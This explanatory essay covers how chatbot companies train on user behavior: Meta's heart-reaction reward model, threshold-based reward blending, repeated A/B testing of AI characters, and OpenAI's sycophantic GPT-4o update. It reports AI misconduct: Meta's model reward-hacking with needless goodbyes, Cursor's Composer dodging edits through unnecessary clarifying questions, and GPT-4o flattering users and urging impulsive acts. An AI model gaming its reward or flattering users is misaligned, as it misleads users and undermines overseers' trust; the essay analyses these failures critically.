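Chatbot users rarely give explicit feedback, so *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tests implicit signals instead. The study recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers and used webcams to track their gaze as they read responses to 1,336 questions. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. However, the sample is small, and many users would object to an assistant that tracked their eyes.

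### When a longer conversation is a better one

Whether the user continues is an easy signal to collect, since every conversation provides it. But a user may continue because a good answer made them curious or because a poor one forced them to ask again.

A test by Gorgias, a company that provides an AI agent to online stores, shows how easily a company can mistake length for success. Jarboui and Memari (2025), in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy*, wanted to determine when the agent should recommend a product and when it should ask the shopper a question first. Their earlier version used a language model to judge how specific a request was. It often failed because specificity depends on what the store sells. A search for "nails" is vague in a shop with hundreds of nail products but quite specific in a beauty store with only a few.

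The new version searches the store's catalog, scores the 50 closest products for relevance and calculates how evenly the scores are spread:

B = −(Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ) / log k

Here k is the number of products and Pᵢ is product i's share of the total score. B is 0 if one product has the entire score and 1 if all products score equally. The agent recommends a product when B is below a set threshold and asks a question or two when B is above it. Jarboui and Memari planned three settings for merchants, called educational, balanced and pushy, that move this threshold.

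Jarboui and Memari defined success as the average number of exchanges per session. In an A/B test, real shoppers had longer conversations with the new version than with the old one, and Jarboui and Memari described the longer conversations as more engaging. Purchases rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

A clarifying question invites a reply, so an agent that asks more of them will usually have longer conversations, even if the questions don't help. The number of exchanges therefore doesn't show whether a shopper found a better product this way or had to answer questions they didn't need.

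Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had a related problem in 2026 when it trained its coding agent, Composer, on reactions from live users. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to a user's code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the reward. The training also made Composer's edits persist 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, according to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post.

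None of the three companies' measures accounted for whether the assistant needed to ask a clarifying question. Meta's thumbs-up model scored such questions too low, while Gorgias's count of exchanges and Cursor's original reward could favor them even when they were unnecessary.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about what long conversations with general assistants contain. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, they had GPT-4o sort user messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, by type. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% were new requests, and 26.5% were "re-attempts with feedback", in which the user refines a request, clarifies it or comments on the response. Just under 5% repeated a request unchanged, and only 1.25% expressed praise.

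In WildChat, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were re-attempts with feedback. A ranker trained to predict whether a user continues would count nearly all of these as successes. Many probably were not, but the category is broad enough to include someone on a sixth draft of a cover letter, who may be making good progress. The responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may need fewer corrections.

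On a companion app like Chai, conversation is the purpose of the product, so continuing to chat is better evidence that people are enjoying themselves. But even there, predicting whether users would accept a response increased retention more than predicting whether they would continue.

Other tests suggest that companies can bring users back without keeping them longer. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a conversational policy trained on user behavior, with about 6,700 users in each group. Seven-day retention was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the existing policy, but active minutes per user did not change. *SERM* (2026) reports that a better relevance model for a search engine reduced negative feedback by 1.2% and query changes by 0.08%, and raised 14-day retention by 0.04%. The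 last two effects are tiny, but they fit the idea that people return to a service that takes less effort to use.

Interpreting each behavior in context may work better than giving it a fixed meaning. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) does this for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Its model first classifies each behavior as a good or bad sign and then predicts how satisfied the user was. During training, the model earns extra reward for correctly interpreting the behaviors that most affect the final prediction. X's value model usually rewards a predicted reply, even an angry one.

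### Learning from what users write next

A follow-up message shows that the user stayed. Users also often use it to explain what was wrong with the last response, which they can't do with a tap or a swipe. Several research groups have tried to train models on these explanations.

The simplest method is to make responses that drew praise more likely and those that drew complaints less likely. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in two large collections of conversations. In the examples the researchers read, users often praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request, so training on praise could weaken a model's safeguards.

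Liu and colleagues then tried to learn from the content of complaints. They gave a stronger model the original request, the poor response and the user's complaint, had it write a better response, and trained on the results. This helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones, and they concluded that such feedback is noisy.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They had a model insert errors into good answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. They then asked two models to improve the flawed answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The smaller model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7%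 without it.

Another AI model then judged which revision was better. When the larger model had fixed the error only with feedback, the judge picked the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34%, but this is less certain because the automated check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotators there. A company that relies on AI judges to test its ranker could therefore discard some of the most useful information its users provide.

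Some feedback applies only to the person who gives it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filtering model classified only 48% of the real feedback as relevant to everyone who asked the same question. The rest included requests such as making a pasta recipe vegan.

Jin and colleagues handle this by giving the reward model a written summary of each user's preferences, drawn from past conversations. The system generates 64 responses to a request, and the reward model scores them for that user. Training then makes responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and those like the lowest-scoring one less likely. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred detailed answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so a reward model that ignored the user would often favor the wrong style. Of these methods, this one is the most like a feed's ranker, because it can score the same response differently for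 different people.

It is also possible to learn from follow-ups without a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how a model responds to a message with how it would have responded if it had already seen the user's next one. For each token yᵢ of the original response, they calculate

Aᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

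where x is the conversation so far and o is the user's next message. If seeing o makes a token less likely, A is negative and training reduces that token's probability in similar situations. If seeing o makes it more likely, training increases it.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains, so the unwanted words get negative values. If the complaint cuts a word's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, its value A is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If the user changes the subject instead, the values stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. A label that recorded only whether the user continued would be the same in both cases.

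Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because they contained feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five main measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The gains were smaller when the model was trained on randomly chosen conversations, and it got slightly worse at hard math and coding questions.

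The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's responses beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit this to push a model toward unsafe or manipulative behavior, because the method cannot distinguish good feedback from bad. If a user asks for a more flattering review of their novel, the method treats the request as a correction, as it would if they had pointed out a factual error.

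## Blending objectives: weighing user approval against helpfulness and safety

Because user reactions can reward bad behavior as well as good, companies that train on them usually add other objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, and must decide how heavily to weigh each one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this in Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant, using the heart reactions people leave on its responses.

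### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold on a response to give it a heart, and about one response in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by testing how well each type of feedback on a user's first day predicted whether that user would still be active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for how many prompts the user sent on the first day and how often the user asked for images.

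A heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. Odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving, so if 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean 31.6% stay.

These are correlations, and people who like the assistant probably leave more hearts and also return more often, so getting them to leave more hearts may not increase retention. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for a reaction this rare. The biggest increase Meta achieved, 28%, raised the average rate by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to return, and if the ratio counts hearts per response, an increase of that size would raise the odds of retention by only about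 0.02%.

### A model that predicts hearts

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model, called P[Love], to predict whether a response will get a heart. They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, and gave it a million examples from real conversations. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the response and a label showing whether the user had left a heart. A random sample of that size would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the number to 100,000.

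On later conversations, when P[Love] scored one response with a heart and one without, it gave the one with the heart a higher score about 85% of the time. In earlier A/B tests of ten versions of the assistant, the average P[Love] score on 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to get hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the scores predict hearts once a version is trained to raise them.

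P[Love] mostly measured tone. Users tended to leave hearts on encouraging messages, farewells and factual answers they believed, but P[Love] was poor at telling accurate responses from inaccurate ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped little, and Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

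### Three tasks instead of one score

X's value model gives each post a single score by adding up weighted predictions. The equivalent for an assistant would score every response on all three objectives:

R(x, y) = 0.7 × H(x, y) + 0.3 × S(x, y) + w × L(x, y)

Here H, S and L are the scores from the helpfulness, safety and heart reward models, and w is the weight on hearts. Han and colleagues used these weights, but they never added the scores for a single response. They set up three training tasks, each with its own reward model and prompts:

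- Helpfulness used instructions and reasoning problems, some from annotators and some from real users.
- Safety used adversarial prompts, which try to get harmful answers out of the model.
- Hearts used messages from real users.

Training therefore maximizes, roughly,

0.7 × E_H[H] + 0.3 × E_S[S] + w × E_L[L]

where each E is an average over one task's prompts only. Han and colleagues trained a baseline model with w = 0, a moderate one with w = 0.1 and an aggressive one with w = 0.3. Since they kept the other two weights fixed, hearts had 9% of the total weight in the moderate model and 23% in the aggressive one.

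They adapted this method from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), another Meta project. At each step, the system calculates how to change the policy to raise each task's reward, multiplies each change by the task's weight and adds the results. Xu and colleagues argue that no single blend of scores suits every prompt. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness might work for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. With separate tasks, the system can score answers to dangerous prompts on safety alone.

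But this also means that only the heart score counts on a heart prompt. Suppose a user asks how to fix a spreadsheet formula and the policy replies with a cheerful goodbye. If the message belongs to the heart task, the poor help doesn't lower the response's score, whereas it would lower a summed score. The helpfulness task can discourage such replies only indirectly, through the neural network that all three tasks adjust.

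The policy was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It generated four responses to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Each run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 processors.

### What happened with real users

Meta randomly assigned users to the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts. The first and last rows below show how the models behaved with more or less weight on hearts. The middle rows show results from tests on fixed sets of prompts.

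| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline model gets about 100 hearts per 100,000 responses. Over the same number of responses, the moderate model gets about 10 more hearts than the baseline and writes 1,280 more responses containing "bye". The aggressive model gets 28 more hearts than the baseline and writes about 2,080 more responses containing "bye", or 74 for each extra heart.

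Some of these goodbyes were probably appropriate, but others clearly were not. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive model wished them well and said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and report seeing it in the aggressive model but not in the moderate one. Yet in one of their examples of how the moderate model differed from the baseline, a user says hello and the moderate model replies that it was nice chatting.

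The goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. At that rate, 2,080 more such messages would add only about two hearts. Most of the other 26 probably came from a change in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

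Both models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People often leave a heart when a conversation is ending, so this training favored responses that end it. Chai's ranker, which predicted whether users would continue, had instead made conversations longer. Training for different measures of user approval can therefore change an assistant's behavior in opposite ways.

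Nie and colleagues check Meta's AI characters by comparing how often a phrase or other feature of style appears in high-scoring and low-scoring responses. The same check could have revealed the problem before training. It would probably have flagged "bye", because the word appeared so often in messages with hearts.

### How certain the gains and losses are

Meta randomized users, but Han and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if every prompt were independent. One user may send dozens of prompts, and some users leave hearts far more readily than others. A million prompts therefore provide less information than they would if each came from a different person, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

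This matters most for the moderate model. Its 9.7% gain has a published 95% interval of about 0.7% to 18.7%, and widening that interval by less than a tenth would make it include zero. The aggressive model's interval runs from about 19% to 37% and would have to be almost three times as wide to include zero. The evidence that a heart weight of 0.3 increased hearts is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that a weight of 0.1 did is weaker.

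Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate model and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because this type of reward model has no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score would shrink the 16% fall to about 2% without changing how the responses compare. The differences between scores are more informative, because a formula can convert them into probabilities. The aggressive model scored 0.25 points below the baseline, so the baseline's response should win about 56% of comparisons with it. The moderate model's gap of 0.07 points gives the baseline about 52%. These estimates are rough because they apply an average gap to every prompt, but they suggest a moderate loss of quality in the aggressive model and a slight loss in the moderate one.

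Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate model and by about the same amount in the aggressive one, so tripling the heart weight caused no visible further increase. Han and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. They conclude that training for hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, but that description is too favorable to the aggressive model.

They also found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, which makes the loss of helpfulness look odd. One explanation is that responses people love tend to be helpful, but training can raise the heart score in other ways, such as by adding warmth. Another, from Han and colleagues, is that training runs for a fixed number of steps and can move the policy only so far from its starting point, so optimizing for hearts leaves less room to improve everything else.

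### Counting approval only above a threshold

A company can reduce the weight on hearts, as Meta did with its moderate model. It can also count hearts only when a response is good enough in other ways. To remedy the repeated goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, on the theory that the helpfulness model would give "bye" a high score when a user is leaving and a lower one elsewhere.

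With a similar condition for safety, the formula becomes

R(x, y) = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × S + w × L × [1 if H ≥ t_H and S ≥ t_S, otherwise 0]

where t_H and t_S are the lowest acceptable scores for helpfulness and safety. Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord, and the model drafts three replies. Reply A explains the legal steps in a dry tone. Reply B is full of sympathy but vague about what to do. Reply C explains nearly as much as A and is friendlier. All three are equally safe, with a score of 0.95, and each reward model uses a scale from 0 to 1.

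| Reply | Helpfulness | Hearts | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.3 and t_H = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, dry | 0.80 | 0.10 | **0.855** | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| B: sympathetic, vague | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.760 | **0.940** | 0.670 |
| C: thorough, friendly | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.850 | 0.930 | **0.930** |

The dry reply narrowly wins when hearts have a small weight, but the vague one wins when the weight is raised. With the threshold, B loses its bonus for hearts and C comes first. The threshold lets the company give hearts a substantial weight among replies that are already useful, without letting hearts make up for a poor answer. To apply it, though, Meta would have to run its helpfulness model on the heart prompts, which its separate tasks didn't require.

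The threshold also has to mean the same thing for every prompt, but a raw reward score of 0.7 might be excellent for one question and poor for another. Xu and colleagues therefore compare each response's score with that of a baseline response to the same prompt, and convert the difference into an estimated probability that the new response is better. A threshold of 0.5 would then allow credit for hearts only if a response is estimated to be at least as helpful as the baseline.

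Xu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on five tasks, including raising predicted user engagement. Programs they call judges checked each response, for example by running code against its tests. A response that failed any check earned no reward, however high its reward model score. The researchers compared this method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a single reward model trained on all the preference data.

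The best constrained model for coding and the PPO model reached the same predicted engagement score, 0.81. On HumanEval, a programming test, the PPO model's score without worked examples fell from 15% to 0.6%, while the constrained model's rose to 76%. The constrained method's coding also deteriorated without the judges, which suggests that their checks accounted for much of the difference. But the constrained model broke safety rules in 5% of tests, compared with 3% for the PPO model. The engagement score came from the same predictor that supplied the training data for the engagement reward, so the experiment doesn't show how real users would react.

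Changing the weights may not be enough when one objective is much easier to meet than another, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO*. They trained a model to solve math problems correctly in no more than 4,000 tokens. The model learned to keep its answers short first, because that was much easier than getting them right, and its accuracy fell somewhat. Halving the weight on length barely changed how many answers ran over the limit. Liu and colleagues then gave credit for length only when the answer was correct. With their own training method, this raised accuracy on a set of hard competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

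A cheerful tone may likewise be easier to learn than a better answer. If so, requiring a minimum helpfulness score would protect quality better than lowering the weight on heart reactions. But while a program can check a math answer against the correct one, helpfulness scores come from another reward model with its own flaws, so a policy could learn to reach the minimum score without being helpful.

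### Constraints on the average

A company may instead require a minimum average score and leave individual responses free to fall below it:

maximize E[L], subject to E[H] ≥ t_H and E[S] ≥ t_S

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, explain how training can enforce such limits. It maximizes

E[L] + μ_H × (E[H] − t_H) + μ_S × (E[S] − t_S)

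and keeps adjusting the multipliers μ_H and μ_S, which act as weights. If average helpfulness is below its threshold, μ_H rises and training puts more emphasis on helpfulness. Once the average is above the threshold, μ_H falls, but never below zero. The company sets the results it will accept, and training finds the weights.

An average can hide bad cases. If the threshold for average safety were 0.9, nine responses that scored 1 would make up for one that scored 0. A threshold for each response is stricter, so it suits harms that a company can't offset with good answers elsewhere. With either kind of threshold, a policy rewarded for hearts alone is not rewarded for further gains in helpfulness once it reaches the minimum. Keeping helpfulness in the sum, as in the deposit example, rewards those gains.

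Moskovitz and colleagues also use upper limits to stop training from pushing a reward too high. They trained GPT-2 on everyday dialogue using two automatic scores, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. As training raised either score, a separate measure of text quality first improved and then declined. The best stopping point for each score depended on the other score. A similar cap on P[Love] would stop rewarding warmth beyond a certain point, but finding that point would require a quality measure that doesn't depend on hearts.

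Developers can sometimes apply thresholds without retraining the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that applies them while the model is writing a response, maximizing one objective and keeping the others at an acceptable level. With a minimum set for harmlessness, the method beat an earlier one for balancing objectives by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. A company like Chai, which steers its model only while the model is responding, could use thresholds this way.

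### Who sets the weights, and on what evidence

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees at most feed companies choose the weights based on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgment. It found little formal guidance for these decisions, even though some had large effects, such as Facebook's choice to count an emoji reaction five times as much as a like. Similarly, Xu and colleagues say that language model developers often set the weights by intuition.

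A threshold is easier to discuss than a weight because it describes a minimum standard, but somebody still has to decide how much harm or unhelpfulness is acceptable. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that loosening a safety threshold made a model more helpful and less harmless. The researchers chose a threshold of 1.495 because they thought it gave a good balance.

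Milli and colleagues propose a rule for choosing weights. It depends partly on how well an action distinguishes items that users would value on reflection from items they would value less, which they call value-faithfulness. It also depends on how noisy the predictions of that action are. If the noise in different predictions is independent, the best weight for users, when creators don't try to game the ranking, is

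wₐ ∝ value-faithfulness of a / variance of the prediction of a

Few people answer surveys, so predictions of survey answers can be noisier than predictions of likes. If survey answers distinguish valued items three times as sharply as likes do, but predictions of them have six times the variance, surveys should get half as much weight as likes. Milli and colleagues applied their approach to data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. Its weights served users better than weights that ignored noise, and also reduced misinformation, though the approach did not target it.

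The rule is for ranking existing items, so it can't directly set the weights for training a policy, but it does show what evidence the heart study lacks. Han and colleagues measured how accurately P[Love] predicts hearts, but not how often people leave hearts on responses they would value on reflection. They write that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", which they check later by looking at the resulting models. The correlation between hearts and retention gives some support to their choice, but they report no retention figures for the three models, so it's unclear whether the extra hearts came with more returning users.

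The researchers chose the heart weight by trying three values, comparing the scores and reading responses. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, so their experiments don't show whether a different balance between those two would have been better. They judged that the moderate model struck a healthy balance. That may be reasonable, but it requires deciding how much helpfulness to give up for more hearts, which can't be determined from the hearts or the helpfulness scores.

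Users affect the result by leaving hearts, but some have much more influence than others. People leave hearts most often when they are bonding with the assistant, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, while someone who uses it for spreadsheets may never leave one. Both get the same policy, so the habits of people who leave hearts can change the tone of answers for people who don't. X's ranker, by contrast, predicts each person's reactions separately, although it gives those reactions mostly the same weights for everyone.

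For its AI characters, Meta tried a predictor of heart reactions but did not keep it, and Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. OpenAI found with its April 2025 GPT-4o update that adding user approval to an existing mix of rewards can weaken the effect of the other rewards.

P[Love] can also influence an assistant without being part of its training. Han and colleagues propose using it to decide which new models to release, together with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A rule that no release may lower the P[Love] score would make any increase in cheerfulness hard to reverse. If Meta had released the aggressive model under such a rule, it couldn't have replaced it with the moderate one, which was more helpful but scored lower on P[Love].

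## Continuous experimentation: how repeated A/B tests steer an assistant

A company can select models based on user behavior without ever training on it, by releasing only the versions that do well in A/B tests. Each test determines only one release decision, but companies update their assistants often, so the effects accumulate. Meta has published an unusually detailed account of this process for its AI characters.

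### Meta's development cycle

Nie and colleagues set out to raise two engagement metrics, which they call breadth and depth. Training can't raise these directly, because no formula connects a model's weights to how often people come back. The researchers compare the task to climbing a mountain whose shape they can't see. They sample the ground around the current model, estimate which way is up, take a step and check whether they have climbed. One cycle goes as follows:

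1. Meta collects conversations with the current version, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. It then adjusts the mix, so that at least 10% of samples come from the first turn of a conversation and no single character supplies more than 3%.
2. Annotators read these conversations, or chat with a character themselves, and choose the more engaging of two responses. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases.
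3. Meta trains reward models to predict the annotators' choices, and smaller models to predict user signals such as a thumbs-up.
4. Meta trains a new policy. It fine-tunes the model on selected examples, corrects urgent safety and style problems with a small set of comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores.
5. Meta tests the result. Reward models compare its responses with the previous version's, and automated checks count failures such as preachy answers. If it does well, Meta usually gives it to 10% of traffic for seven days and compares it with the current version on another 10%.
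6. Meta launches the new version, and its conversations supply the data for the next cycle.

Meta released eight versions this way between August 19, 2024 and March 25, 2025, or about one a month.

### How Meta measures engagement

Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters:

breadth = (1/n) × Σᵢ Ȳᵢ

Here n is the number of users in the group, and Ȳᵢ is the share of periods in the test week in which user i engaged at all. If the periods are days, Ȳᵢ is about 0.29 for someone who chats on two of the seven days and 0 for someone who never chats.

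Depth measures how much people do once they engage:

depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)

Sᵢ is user i's total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent. For both metrics, Meta reports the lift, the percentage difference between the group with the new version and the group with the old one.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but depth averages messages only over the people who engaged, and the version affects who engages. Suppose 1,000 people get the old version. Three hundred of them send 25 messages each, 100 send 5 each, and the rest send none. Depth is 8,000 / 400, or 20. In a matching group, the new version puts off the 100 light users and changes nothing for anyone else. Depth rises by 25%, to 7,500 / 300, or 25, although nobody wrote more and the total number of messages fell. A version that instead attracted another 100 light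 users would lower depth to 17, although the total would rise.

Breadth would fall in the first case and rise in the second, so it helps to read the two metrics together. But breadth can stay level if some light users leave while heavy users come back on more days. Meta could avoid this problem by dividing total engagement by the number of people in the group, including those who never engaged. Nie and colleagues don't report that average.

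### Eight launches

The table shows how each version compared with the one in use at the time. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The win rates show how often a reward model preferred the new version's response to the old one's. Meta calculated them separately for conversations with real users and for internal ones, in which staff and contractors chat with the characters.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
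|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 19, 2024 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 11 | +1.73%* | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 30 | +2.09%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 25 | +4.47%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 25 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 5, 2025 | +2.12%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
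| 15 | March 25 | +0.41% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both metrics, although Nie and colleagues write that seven did. Each metric rose in seven launches, but breadth fell slightly with version 8 and depth fell with version 12. Four versions had significant gains on both.

If every gain had lasted, and each version had replaced the one it was tested against, the gains would have compounded to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth in seven months. The true figures are probably lower, because companies tend to release versions that did well in a noisy test, and some of those did well by luck. Nie and colleagues also found that overall engagement rose during this period, but they don't attribute all of the growth to the new models.

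These gains don't show whether the extra conversation was good for users. Nie and colleagues say the characters serve entertainment, social connection and well-being, but report no measure of well-being or regret. They did track other kinds of quality, such as the share of responses that violated a character's instructions, which fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Meta also ran safety checks before each release. A version could pass all of these checks and still keep people chatting longer than they would have liked.

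### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 scored very well on real users' conversations, but on internal ones a reward model scored the previous version higher more often than not. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the policy too closely to the user conversations used to build the reward model, and had pushed it toward responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The A/B test was useful because it showed that real users didn't like Version 12 as much as its high reward scores suggested.

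Meta then set its 65% ceiling on win rates, with 60% as the ideal. The launch figures give this rule little support, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user traffic and had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%.

Meta also watches for disagreement between the two win rates, a warning sign that distinguishes version 12 more clearly. Its win rates were 27 points apart, while the next largest gap was 11 points. But one failure in eight launches is too little evidence to show that either warning sign is reliable. Both are also meant to protect the engagement metrics from a flawed reward model, so neither would reveal a flaw in those metrics.

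### Why the cycle needs fresh conversations

Reward models go out of date quickly. Meta trained one on comparisons collected up to November 18, 2024, and it agreed with annotators on only 54.6% of the next batch from interactive chats, where guessing would get 50%. After Meta added that batch to the training data, agreement rose to 66.9%.

The policy also learns more from recent conversations. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from those with older versions. In an A/B test, the first copy beat the second by 10.6% on depth and 1.6% on breadth. A company that can repeat the cycle quickly therefore has an advantage in raising engagement.

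Fresh conversations also contain the previous version's habits. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so that training couldn't reward their use. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was imitating the emojis in earlier turns of its training conversations. Meta now cleans up those earlier turns as well. Without that step, a habit one version picked up could grow in the next, even if neither annotators nor users liked it.

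### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's A/B test caught a bad version. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests favored one that the company had to withdraw within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

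*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers built many candidates and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, which OpenAI then tested on some of its users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

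OpenAI also had staff try out each candidate by hand, in what it called a vibe check. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. One member said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers found the behavior slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

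OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the company gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the update also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

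That previous version, GG, had problems too. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. Rolling back the latest release doesn't undo changes that passed earlier tests.

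The reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH can't be blamed for all of the crises, because it was the default for only a few days and the reporters describe harmful conversations that went on through the spring and summer.

A longer A/B test might not have stopped the release. Testers noticed the problem before launch, and the public noticed it within two days. The bigger difficulty was that OpenAI measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which flattery can improve. People in the test also saw only their own conversations, and a compliment may seem sincere until they see others post the same one online.

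In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers. The testers were right about HH. But OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers dislike a version that turns out well, so it is hard to know how many good updates a tester veto would block.

### Did OpenAI change its launch decisions?

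In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it would block a launch over problems such as deception, hallucination or a bad personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to early testing, and explain the known limitations of each update.

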